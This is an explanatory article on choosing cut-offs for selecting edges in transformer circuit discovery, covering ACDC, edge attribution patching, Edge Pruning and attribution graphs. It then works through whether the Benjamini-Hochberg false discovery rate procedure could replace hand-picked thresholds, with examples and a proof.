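# Controlling the false discovery rate when selecting circuit edges: can Benjamini-Hochberg replace hand-chosen thresholds?

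## Edges, patching and false positives

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a neural network computes in terms of its internal parts. One of its tasks, circuit discovery, is to find the small set of connections in a trained network that produces a particular behaviour. Most methods score every connection and keep those that pass a cut-off, which a researcher usually picks by hand. In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed that people who test many hypotheses at once should control the expected share of false positives among their positive results. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure computes a cut-off from the data for this purpose. Whether it can replace the hand-picked cut-off in circuit discovery depends on what a connection's score measures and what counts as a false positive.

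### A transformer as a graph

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector called an embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another's, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

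Heads and MLP blocks add their output to the vector they read. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. They describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it. Because the stream is a sum, a head in the tenth layer can read what a head in the second layer wrote.

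This additive structure lets researchers draw the model as a graph. The nodes are the embedding, the attention heads, the MLP blocks and the logits. An edge connects one node's output to another node's input, and every node has an edge to every later node in the computation. A circuit is a subset of these edges that researchers propose as an explanation of the model's behaviour on one task.

Even a small model has many edges. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 for GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. This number follows from the model's architecture, which has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block. Each head has three inputs that count as separate destinations for edges: the query and key inputs together determine which positions the head attends to, and the value input determines what it copies from them. A head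 in the first layer can receive only the embedding, a head in the second layer can also receive the first layer's 13 outputs, and each later layer adds 13 more possible sources. This gives 31,320 edges into heads. Another 1,014 edges lead into MLP blocks and 157 into the logits. A graph with a separate node for each head at each token position would have many more.

### Indirect object identification

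The example throughout is a task from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. In "When Mary and John went to the store ...", the natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple rule gives the right answer: collect the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

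The measure of success is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which is positive when the model prefers the right name. Across 100,000 such sentences, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56, and the model preferred the right name in 99.3% of them. Since a difference in logits is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, a value of 3.56 means "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this measure more than the alternatives when they give different results. Raising both logits equally leaves the difference unchanged, so components that only promote names in general don't affect it. A component can also change it slightly without changing which word the model ranks first.

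Patching also requires a second, corrupted prompt that removes the behaviour and changes as little else as possible. Hanna and colleagues replace the second "John" with a third name such as "Sally", so that no name occurs twice and the model assigns similar probabilities to "Mary" and "John". The choice of corrupted prompt determines what the experiment can detect. Both prompts are English sentences whose next word should be a name, so an edge that carries only this information has the same value in both, and swapping them does nothing. An edge that carries the fact that "John" has already appeared will have a different value in each prompt.

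Such pairs are easy to generate for indirect object identification. For ordinary data, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) say in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that constructing good pairs is the practical bottleneck. This helps explain why work on circuits keeps returning to indirect object identification. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose the task partly because the right answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score, and because the template varies along controlled dimensions.

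Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads. Near the end of the computation, "name mover" heads attend to a name and copy it to the output. "S-inhibition" heads, which come earlier, write into the name movers' queries and steer their attention away from the repeated name. The connection from an S-inhibition head to the query input of a name mover head is therefore one edge that matters for this task.

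### Patching one edge

Activation patching replaces an activation, meaning a value computed inside the network, with the value it takes on another input, and measures how the output changes. For a single edge from node u to node v, it takes three forward passes, that is, three runs of the model from input to output:

1. Run the clean prompt. Store the output of every node, and record the logit difference.
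2. Run the corrupted prompt and store the output of every node again.
3. Run the clean prompt once more, but when the computation reaches v, take u's clean output out of v's input and put u's corrupted output in its place. Let everything after v proceed as usual, and record the new logit difference.

If z(u) is the output of u on the clean prompt and z′(u) its output on the corrupted one, the third pass changes the input of v as follows:

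patched input to v = clean input to v − z(u) + z′(u)

Every other node that reads u still receives the clean value, which distinguishes patching an edge from patching a whole component. *PatchLens* (2026), which presents the method to non-experts, also uses three passes, but it swaps the entire activation at one layer and position, so the change reaches everything downstream.

An edge's score is the logit difference on the clean run minus the logit difference after patching the edge. If the difference is 3.5 on the clean run and 3.2 after patching, the score is 0.3. Scores can also be negative. Wang and colleagues found heads that lower the correct name's logit, and patching their direct connection to the output raises the logit difference. Hanna and colleagues therefore rank edges by the absolute value of the score.

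The first two passes can be reused for every edge, but the third must be repeated for each one, which takes more than 32,000 runs per pair of prompts. Many researchers therefore use attribution patching, a gradient-based approximation that scores all edges at once.

An edge can score near zero even if the model uses it, because the score only measures how much the output changes when that edge is corrupted and the rest of the model is left intact. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with two components, A and B, that feed a third. If the third needs both signals, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, so this kind of patching finds both. If either signal is enough, corrupting only one changes nothing. GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. Patching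 clean values into the corrupted run instead can reveal such alternatives, but it misses components that work only in combination.

### From scores to false positives

An edge's score for one pair of prompts is deterministic, because repeating the same three passes gives the same number. The randomness comes from the selection of prompts. Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates, filling in names from a list of 100 and places and objects from lists of 20 words. Hanna and colleagues used 1,000 sentences from the same generator. An edge's average score over a sample like these will differ somewhat from its average over all the sentences the generator could produce. An edge whose average over all those sentences is zero will therefore still show a small effect in most samples.

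For this and other reasons, a circuit's edges can vary a good deal between extractions. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, three times for each type of input. Depending on the model and the input, between 27% and 79% of the edges appeared in only one or two of the three circuits. The circuits did the task about equally well, which suggests that many of the unstable edges were interchangeable parts of a redundant mechanism rather than errors. But a researcher cannot tell from a single extraction which edges would reappear in another.

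Statistical testing accounts for sampling variation by starting from a null hypothesis, a precise statement that there is no effect. For an edge, a natural null hypothesis is that its mean score over the whole population of prompts is zero; another is that it scores no higher than it would in an untrained network. An edge is null if its null hypothesis is true. The p-value is the probability of a score at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. It is often misread as the probability that the edge is null. A researcher who selects every edge with a p-value of at most 0.05 has a 5% chance of selecting any given null edge. Each null edge selected is a false positive, or false discovery.

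A 5% risk of a false positive may be tolerable when testing one edge, but not when testing every edge in a model, which is the multiple-comparisons problem. If no edge in GPT-2 small had any effect on the task, testing all 32,491 at the 0.05 level would still select about 1,625 on average. Correlation between edges does not change this average, because expected values add regardless of dependence, but it does change how far the count in any one analysis is likely to fall from 1,625.

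These numbers are large compared with the circuits that researchers report. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) ran an automated search on GPT-2 small that kept 68 edges for a different task, comparing years. Hanna and colleagues aim for circuits with 1 to 2% of the edges, roughly 325 to 650. Suppose 400 edges matter for indirect object identification and the tests detect all of them. The other 32,091 edges would add about 1,605 false positives, so four out of five edges on the resulting list would be null.

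In this example, the false positive rate, which is the share of null edges that get selected, is 5%. The false discovery proportion, which is the share of selected edges that are null, is 80%, and this is the figure that matters to someone reading the list. Conmy and colleagues report false positive rates, counting a selected edge as false if it is missing from a circuit that earlier researchers had worked out. This comparison requires no null hypothesis, but the reference circuit may itself contain mistakes.

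### Three ways to count errors

Let R be the number of edges selected in one analysis and V the number of null edges among them. R is known once the analysis is done; V is not. The false discovery proportion (FDP) is the share of null edges among the edges selected:

FDP = V / max(R, 1)

The maximum in the denominator only makes the proportion zero when the analysis selects nothing. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of this proportion over repetitions of the analysis, here with fresh samples of prompts:

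FDR = E[FDP]

The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of selecting at least one null edge:

FWER = P(V ≥ 1)

The FDP is at most 1, and it is zero whenever V is zero, so the FDR never exceeds the FWER. If every edge is null, any selection has an FDP of 1 and the two rates are equal. Benjamini and Hochberg pointed out this equivalence, and also that the FDR is smaller in other cases. A procedure that only has to control the FDR can therefore select more edges.

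Controlling the family-wise error rate (FWER) is stricter than controlling the false discovery rate. The simplest way to hold the FWER at 0.05 is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests. For GPT-2 small, this gives a p-value cut-off of about 0.0000015. If an edge's average score is normally distributed, it would have to lie about 4.8 standard errors from zero to pass, compared with 1.96 for a single test. Many edges with real but modest effects would fail unless the sample of prompts were very large.

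Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how the list will be used. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, which looks for the parts of a model that may be involved in a task, from confirmatory patching, which checks a proposed circuit. In exploratory work, researchers investigate the listed edges further by looking at the attention patterns of the heads they connect and running more experiments on them. A false edge wastes some of that time, but a missed edge may never be examined. On a list of 400 edges, some 40 false ones may be acceptable, and an FDR of 10% allows roughly that many. Because the FDR is a proportion, it allows fewer false edges on a shorter list, where 40 out of 50 would make the list useless. The FWER suits cases where a single false edge would undermine the conclusion.

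The FDR is an average over many analyses, but a researcher usually has only one, and its list of selected edges can contain a much higher proportion of null edges than the stated rate. For example, a procedure that selects no null edges in nine analyses out of ten, and only null edges in the tenth, has an FDR of 10%. Correlation between edges makes such large deviations from the average more likely.

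Even so, stating an FDR of 10% would give readers some indication of how many edges were selected only because of the particular prompts in the sample, as long as the p-values are valid and the procedure's assumptions hold for the edges of a neural network. In the standard method that Hanna and colleagues describe, an edge joins the circuit if patching it changes the metric by more than some threshold. A threshold of, say, 0.1 logits sets how large an effect must be, but readers can't use it to judge how many of the selected edges are false positives.

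## How circuit discovery methods choose a cut-off

Methods developed since 2023 set the cut-off on the error that removing an edge may add, the number of edges to keep, the share of edges to remove (the circuit's sparsity), or a share of the total influence on the output, rather than on the effect of patching an edge. In every case, a researcher chooses the value.

### A limit on the error from each removal

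Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand, deciding after each patching experiment where to look next. Conmy and colleagues automated this search in 2023 with ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). ACDC starts with the whole model and removes edges one at a time, checking how far the remaining circuit's predictions move from the full model's.

ACDC measures this distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If P is the full model's distribution over the next token and Q is the circuit's, then

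KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log [P(t) / Q(t)]

where the sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. To obtain the circuit's predictions, ACDC runs the clean prompt with corrupted values on every edge outside the circuit. Let D(H) be the average KL divergence between the full model and a circuit H over the sample of prompts. The search then goes as follows:

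1. Put every edge of the model into H.
2. Take the next node, starting from the logits and working back towards the embedding. For each edge e that leads into this node, run the circuit with e removed as well.
3. If D(H without e) − D(H) < τ, remove e permanently. Otherwise keep it.
4. Return to step 2 until no nodes are left.

The researcher chooses the threshold τ (tau), and a higher value removes more edges. Published values range from 0.00025 to 0.56, depending on the model and the task, and papers often give little reason for their choice. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025), for instance, reports a τ of 0.03 for indirect object identification and explains only that lower values give larger circuits.

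ACDC's threshold, τ, limits the error from each removal but not the total error. Bayat Makou and colleagues used a τ of 0.00063 for the largest of their Pythia models, and the finished circuit had a KL divergence of 0.50, almost 800 times τ. An edge has no fixed score in ACDC because its effect depends on which edges the search has already removed, and therefore on τ and the order of the search, so trying another threshold means repeating the whole search.

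### A fixed number of edges

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the search with a form of attribution patching that they call edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from node u to node v, with z(u) and z′(u) again standing for u's clean and corrupted outputs, the score is

score(u→v) = (z′(u) − z(u)) · g(v)

Here g(v) is the gradient of the loss with respect to v's input on the clean prompt, and the loss is the negative of the logit difference. The difference in brackets is exactly how much patching the edge would change v's input. The gradient is the rate at which the loss responds to small changes in that input, so multiplying it by the bracketed difference estimates how much patching would change the loss.

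For example, suppose the vectors have only two numbers, and u's output is (1.0, 0.5) on the clean prompt and (0.2, 0.5) on the corrupted one. If the gradient at v is (−0.4, 0.3), the score is (−0.8)(−0.4) + (0)(0.3) = 0.32, so EAP predicts that patching the edge would lower the logit difference by 0.32. Two forward passes give the outputs of all nodes and one backward pass gives all the gradients, after which scoring the edges takes only simple arithmetic.

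Syed and colleagues average the scores over pairs of prompts, sort the edges by absolute score and keep the top k. They report results for every k and don't recommend a particular one. On two of three tasks, EAP recovered the circuits that earlier researchers had found better than ACDC did.

EAP scores are poor estimates of the real patching effects. On a task where a four-layer model completes Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variance in the patching scores and overstated the effects by a factor of about two. A threshold of 0.1 on an EAP score is therefore not equivalent to one of 0.1 on a measured effect.

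One source of error is a flat gradient. If the loss barely responds to small changes around the clean input but drops or rises further away, EAP gives the edge a score near zero although patching it would matter. Hanna and colleagues addressed this with integrated gradients, a technique that averages the gradient over several points between two inputs. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the embeddings x and x′ of the clean and corrupted prompts in m steps and uses the average gradient:

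score(u→v) = (z′(u) − z(u)) · (1/m) Σₖ g(v at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m

With m = 1 this is ordinary EAP. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5. The blending also allows KL divergence as the loss. Plain EAP can't use it, because the KL divergence between the model and itself is at its minimum on the clean prompt, where every gradient is zero. On all six tasks in their study, EAP-IG scores correlated above 0.8 with real patching scores, though their absolute errors were not consistently smaller than EAP's.

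Keeping the top k edges can leave heads that have no path to the output or that receive only corrupted inputs, and the edges attached to those heads are useless. Hanna and colleagues therefore build the circuit outwards from the logits. At each step, they consider only edges that lead into a node already in the circuit, then add the one with the highest absolute score and its source node. After n steps, they delete any node left without inputs or outputs, along with its edges.

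This last step can remove many edges. For subject–verb agreement, where the model chooses between forms such as "is" and "are", the step removed every edge from the EAP circuits of 100 and 200 edges and cut a circuit of 1,000 edges to 807. EAP had left out the edge from the embedding to the first MLP block, which much of the rest of the circuit depends on. The greedy construction adds an edge only after its target node has joined the circuit, however high the edge's score, so the final circuit doesn't correspond to a single cut-off on the scores.

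Hanna and colleagues tried values of n from 30 to 1,000, going up to 2,000 if necessary, and judged each circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. They put it on a scale where 0 is the model's performance on corrupted prompts and 1 its performance on clean ones:

faithfulness = (circuit − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

For indirect object identification, the mean logit difference was 3.80 on clean prompts and 0.03 on corrupted ones, so the 85% target corresponds to a logit difference of about 3.23. With the logit difference as the loss, EAP and EAP-IG circuits levelled off near 60% on this task, so a larger n doesn't always help.

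### A target sparsity

EAP and EAP-IG score each edge as if the rest of the model were intact. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, instead treat the selection of edges as a training problem, in which all edges compete at once. Each edge gets an adjustable weight w between 0 and 1 that mixes its clean and corrupted values:

input to v = Σ [w(u,v) z(u) + (1 − w(u,v)) z′(u)]

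where the sum runs over all nodes u that feed v. The model's own parameters stay fixed. Training adjusts only the edge weights, lowering the KL divergence between the full model and the circuit while a penalty pushes the sparsity towards a target. At the end, a threshold of about 0.5 rounds each weight to 0 or 1.

The researcher's main choice is the target sparsity, which sets the circuit's size only indirectly. Bhaskar and colleagues found that training usually settles slightly below the target, and they advise setting it above 1, a sparsity no circuit can reach. An edge's final weight isn't an estimate of its effect, because the weight depends on which other edges remain.

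Comparing circuits of the same size separates the effect of the scoring from that of the cut-off. Bhaskar and colleagues compared circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small at 96.6% sparsity, which leaves roughly 1,100 edges. With 200 training prompts, the KL divergence was 0.25 for Edge Pruning, 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for EAP. EAP took 21 seconds, Edge Pruning 46 minutes and ACDC more than five hours. The researchers also used Edge Pruning to find a circuit of 1,041 edges in CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.87 million. The circuit answered 79% of true-or-false logic questions correctly, compared with 82% for the full model.

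Later work differs in which number the researcher fixes. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), an automated search adjusts the rounding threshold until sparsity is close to 98%, with no guarantee that a path remains from input to output. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) first discards edges with low EAP scores and then runs Edge Pruning on the rest. The first of these two cut-offs must be loose enough to keep parts such as the S-inhibition heads, which may have low scores individually but matter in combination. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) learns masks over nodes instead of edges and compares circuits at a given loss, so the researcher fixes the performance and the circuit's size follows from it.

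### A share of the total influence

Attribution graphs use smaller parts than heads and MLP blocks. Researchers train a transcoder, a network that imitates an MLP block using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The graph's nodes for a given prompt are the active features, the token embeddings and the output logits. As *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, freezing the attention patterns and other nonlinear parts at their values on that prompt makes the model locally linear, so researchers can calculate each feature's direct effect on any later one.

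These graphs are too large to read. In *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to an image-generating diffusion model, a typical graph has 900 to 1,000 nodes and 270,000 to 410,000 edges even after features at different positions are merged. Researchers usually rank nodes by their influence on the output along all paths, then keep the smallest set that accounts for a chosen share of the total influence.

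Suppose six features have influences of 50, 20, 10, 8, 7 and 5. A cut-off at 80% of the total influence keeps the first three, and a cut-off at 95% keeps the first five. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) keeps nodes up to 80% of the total and edges up to 98%, and *DifFRACT* uses the same two cut-offs. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) keeps features up to 95% by default, which typically reduces 600 to 5,000 features to 200 to 700.

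A feature with the same influence on two prompts can pass this cut-off on one and fail it on the other, because the result depends on all the other features in the graph. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* instead drops edges whose effect is below a small, fixed threshold and leaves human experts to derive the final circuit.

All four kinds of method remain in use in 2026. Ten of the thirteen algorithms in Seth and colleagues' toolkit belong to the EAP family, including the default, EAP-IG. The six algorithms they tested across several model families include ACDC and IBCircuit, which learns a mask from clean prompts alone. The toolkit omits the two older pruning methods that Conmy and colleagues compared with ACDC in 2023, one that ranked attention heads by their gradients and one that learned masks over whole components. *CLT-Forge* (2026) uses an existing program, Circuit-Tracer,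 to compute and prune attribution graphs.

### How much the cut-off changes

The table gives some published circuit sizes for ACDC. Thresholds are comparable only within the same task and model, because the same rise in KL divergence can be large for one task or model and small for another.

| Source | Task and model | τ | Edges kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conmy and colleagues | Python documentation, four-layer model | 0.005 | 258 of 1,377 |
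| Conmy and colleagues | Python documentation, four-layer model | 0.095 | 34 of 1,377 |
| Conmy and colleagues | Indirect object identification, GPT-2 small | 0.00398 | 443 of 32,923 |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Copying, Pythia-410m | 0.00025 | about 3,500 of 80,581 |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Copying, Pythia-1.4b | 0.00063 | about 2,100 of 80,581 |

In the Python task, the model has to predict the next variable name in a function's documentation. The 34-edge circuit closely resembles the 37-edge circuit that earlier researchers had proposed after studying the model by hand, but it doesn't do the task. Its mean logit difference is −1.7, which means it favours a wrong name. The full model's is 0.48, and the 258-edge circuit's is 0.58. Tuning τ to match the known circuit would therefore lead a researcher to choose a higher threshold than tuning it to match the model's behaviour.

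The threshold also determines which kinds of components appear. Conmy and colleagues recovered nine attention heads in a run on indirect object identification with τ = 0.0575. All nine were among the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues had identified, but none was a negative name mover, a head that lowers the correct name's logit. A run with τ = 0.00398 recovered negative name movers, but also several heads that Wang and colleagues had not described. These could be real parts of the mechanism that the manual study missed or false positives, and we can't tell which from the value of τ.

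Small changes to the threshold matter too. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried eleven thresholds per model, each about 2.5 times the next. Moving one step up or down from the threshold they chose changed the circuit's size by a factor of two to three.

### Comparing methods without choosing a size

If the cut-off has this much effect, a comparison between two methods may only reflect their cut-offs. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, avoid the problem by testing many sizes. Each method ranks the edges, and the benchmark builds ten circuits from the ranking, containing 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the model's edges. It then plots faithfulness against size and computes two areas:

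CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share k of the edges, and both integrals run from 0 to 1. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is higher for circuits that do the task well. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, measures how far the circuit departs from the full model, including by doing the task better, so 0 is the best score. EAP-IG had the best average results on both metrics.

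*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports a competition that used both measures. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found that RelP, another gradient-based method, had the best CMD on three of five tasks with Llama 3.1. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) notes that CMD penalises methods that correctly find components with a negative effect, because they include these components early, which lowers faithfulness.

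Reporting a single circuit still requires picking a point on the curve, and the area is little help in choosing it. The integral weights all shares of edges equally, so the range from 50% to 100% gets half the weight, while the range from 1% to 2%, the size that Hanna and colleagues aim for, gets a hundredth. A hypothetical method with zero faithfulness at every size up to 2% and perfect faithfulness from 5% onwards would have a CMD of about 0.034. EAP-IG scores 0.03 for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Its small circuits may well be much better than those of the hypothetical method, but this can't be determined from the score.

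Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, avoids choosing a circuit size by keeping the scores of all edges as a "soft circuit". This works for comparing tasks, because a rank correlation between two sets of scores needs no cut-off. But to check whether related arithmetic tasks share components, Sun takes the 200 highest-scoring ones.

### The case for choosing by hand

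A researcher can choose a cut-off based on faithfulness, which is usually the property that matters most for explaining a model's behaviour. For example, Hanna and colleagues compare tasks using the smallest circuit that reaches 85% faithfulness. Bayat Makou and colleagues choose among thresholds for which no other threshold gives both a smaller circuit and a lower KL divergence. They make this choice using separate validation prompts from a control condition that favours none of the word frequencies they want to compare.

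Testing a circuit on separate prompts from those used to find it matters because the circuit can fit the peculiarities of the original sample. Bhaskar and colleagues point out that earlier studies evaluated circuits on the same examples they had used to find them. Good faithfulness on separate prompts is evidence that the circuit as a whole works, however the cut-off was chosen. A somewhat arbitrary cut-off also need not affect the conclusions. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' study, neighbouring thresholds changed the size of the circuits two- or threefold, but changed the measure of how well a circuit transfers between word frequencies by at most 5.5 percentage points.

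A hand-chosen threshold can also set a minimum effect size, which a significance test against zero does not. Suppose an edge has a true mean effect of 0.01 logits and its score varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5. Over 100,000 prompts, the standard error of its average score is 0.5/√100,000, or about 0.0016, so the average would typically be about six standard errors from zero. The edge would probably pass even the Bonferroni correction for GPT-2 small, which requires about 4.8 standard errors, although its effect is only 0.3% of the mean logit difference that Wang and colleagues measured. A threshold of 0.1 logits would exclude this edge, but with enough prompts, a significance test will select almost any edge whose true effect isn't zero.

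This advantage is clearest when the score is a measured patching effect. Keeping the top k edges, or the edges that make up 98% of the influence, does not guarantee the same minimum effect across tasks or graphs. These two cut-offs mainly control how much a person has to read, which can be a good reason to use them. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, for example, introduces pruning as an aid to visualisation.

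### How many edges would pass by chance

None of these cut-offs comes with an estimate of how many of the selected edges are null. For a threshold c on the absolute score, the expected number of null edges that pass is

E[V] = Σ P(|score of e| > c)

where the sum runs over all null edges e. To calculate it, a researcher needs to know how much a null edge's score varies from one sample of prompts to another. That information appears in neither τ nor k, nor in a target sparsity or a share of the influence.

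Faithfulness can't replace an estimate of the false discovery rate. Adding a null edge often leaves a circuit's behaviour almost unchanged, so a circuit can contain many null edges and still score well. The full model, for example, has a faithfulness of 1 and contains every null edge. Favouring small circuits removes some of them, but a researcher who stops at 85% faithfulness has no way of knowing how many are left.

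Comparing the whole method with chance doesn't help to choose a cut-off either. Mueller and colleagues include a control that gives every edge a random score. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, this control has a CMD of 0.75, compared with 0.03 for EAP-IG. The gap shows that EAP-IG's ranking as a whole contains a great deal of information about the task, but not at which rank the useful edges end and the accidental ones begin.

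Syed and colleagues used the circuit from Wang and colleagues as their reference and found that only six edges outside it had an absolute EAP score above 0.25. But people mostly run circuit discovery on tasks that have no reference circuit.

Several of the rules also return a circuit when no edge matters for the task. If every edge in a model were null, keeping the top 400 would still return 400 edges, all of them false discoveries. Setting a target sparsity or a share of the influence to keep has the same drawback. ACDC could return an empty circuit if no removal raised the KL divergence by as much as τ, but that would depend on the noise in the sample.

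The number of prompts determines much of that noise. In their experiments on indirect object identification, Conmy and colleagues used 50 sentences from one template, and Hanna and colleagues used 1,000 from many templates. If a null edge's patching score varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, its average over 50 independent prompts has a standard error of 0.07, and its absolute value exceeds a threshold of 0.1 about 16% of the time. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error falls to 0.016, and the edge practically never passes. Among 1,000 such edges, the threshold would let through about 160 with 50 prompts and none with 1,000 prompts.

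## The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure step by step

Unlike a fixed threshold on the scores, p-values reflect how much the scores vary between samples of prompts. The Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure takes one p-value per edge and calculates how small an edge's p-value must be for the edge to be selected. The researcher chooses only q, the false discovery rate they are willing to accept, usually 0.05 or 0.1.

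### The rule and an example

For m edges, the procedure has three steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, and write p(k) for the kth smallest.
2. Find the largest k for which p(k) ≤ kq/m.
3. Select the k edges with the smallest p-values. If no k qualifies, select nothing.

Suppose a researcher tests ten edges at q = 0.05. The limit kq/m then rises in steps of 0.005.

| k | p-value | Limit kq/m | Within its limit? | Selected? |
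|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.005 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.015 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.020 | no | yes |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | yes | yes |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.030 | no | no |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.035 | no | no |
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.040 | no | no |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.045 | no | no |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.050 | no | no |

The largest k that qualifies is 5, so BH selects five edges. A plain cut-off at 0.05 would keep six, and the Bonferroni correction, with a cut-off of 0.05/10 = 0.005, would keep two.

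The fourth edge joins the list although its p-value exceeds its own limit. This makes sense if the limits are read as a condition on the whole list. When a researcher selects every edge with a p-value of at most a, the list contains at most ma null edges on average. If R(a) is the length of that list, a cautious estimate of its false discovery proportion is

estimated FDP = ma / R(a)

A cut-off at the fourth p-value gives an estimated false discovery rate of 0.21/4 = 0.0525, slightly above q. Moving the cut-off to the fifth adds only 0.03 to the expected number of null edges and one edge to the list, so the estimate falls to 0.24/5 = 0.048. At the sixth, it rises to 0.31/6, or about 0.052. Benjamini and Hochberg proved that their rule always gives the longest list for which this estimate is at most q.

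The rule is older than the false discovery rate. According to *Asymptotic Results on Adaptive False Discovery Rate Controlling Procedures* (2010), Seeger reported in 1968 that Eklund had used it in the early 1960s. Simes mentioned it again in 1986, and Hommel showed in 1988 that it does not control the family-wise error rate. Benjamini and Hochberg then defined the false discovery rate, which it does control. One of their examples was a trial of two heart attack treatments with 15 comparisons. At the 0.05 level, Bonferroni found three of them significant, and BH added a fourth, a reduction in deaths with a p-value of 0.0095.

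With q = 0.1, BH would have kept nine of the 15, so the researcher's choice of q still matters a good deal. But q has the same meaning for every task and model, unlike ACDC's τ or a fixed number of edges.

### Why it works for independent p-values

Benjamini and Hochberg proved that the false discovery rate is at most q if the null p-values are independent. In *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate*, Wang (2022) gives a short proof by considering one null edge at a time.

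Let m₀ be the number of null edges and R the number of edges that BH selects. Each selected null edge contributes 1/R to the FDP, and each unselected one contributes 0. The FDR is the expected value of the FDP, so it is the sum of the expected contributions. The proof shows that each of the m₀ null edges contributes exactly q/m on average.

Take one null edge, i, with p-value pᵢ. Replace pᵢ by 0, leave all the other p-values as they are, and run BH. Let Rᵢ be the number of edges it now selects, which is at least 1 because a p-value of 0 is within any limit. With its real p-value, edge i makes the list exactly when

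pᵢ ≤ Rᵢq/m

and in that case R = Rᵢ. To see why, note that BH selects k edges, where k is the largest number such that at least k p-values are no greater than kq/m. Suppose pᵢ is at most Rᵢq/m. Changing it from 0 back to its real value then leaves these counts the same for every k from Rᵢ upwards, so the largest k is still Rᵢ. Conversely, suppose BH selects edge i on a list of r edges. Then pᵢ is at most rq/m, and lowering it to 0 changes none of the counts from r upwards, so Rᵢ must equal r.

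The rest follows from two properties of pᵢ. Because edge i is null, its p-value is at most t with probability t. And because pᵢ is independent of the other p-values, which alone determine Rᵢ, knowing Rᵢ says nothing about pᵢ. If Rᵢ = r, edge i therefore has a probability of rq/m of making the list, and it makes up 1/r of the list when it does. Its expected contribution is

(rq/m) × (1/r) = q/m

The r cancels, so the answer is the same for every value of Rᵢ. Adding up the m₀ null edges gives

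FDR = q × m₀/m

In the ten-edge example, replacing the fourth p-value with 0 still gives a list of five edges, with a cut-off of 0.025. If the fourth edge is null, it has a 2.5% chance of joining the list, and it would then make up a fifth of it. Its expected contribution to the false discovery proportion is therefore 0.025/5 = 0.005. If the other edges had been strong enough to give a list of eight, the fourth edge would have had a 4% chance of joining and would have made up an eighth of the list, so its expected contribution would still have been 0.04/8 = 0.005.

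The null p-values must be independent of each other and of the p-values for edges that matter, but the latter can depend on each other in any way. If null p-values tend to be larger than they should be, the equality becomes an upper bound. Edges in a neural network are unlikely to meet the independence condition, because they share components and their scores come from the same prompts. BH keeps its guarantee under a form of positive dependence called PRDS, and the stricter Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure keeps it under any dependence.

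### How the cut-off adapts

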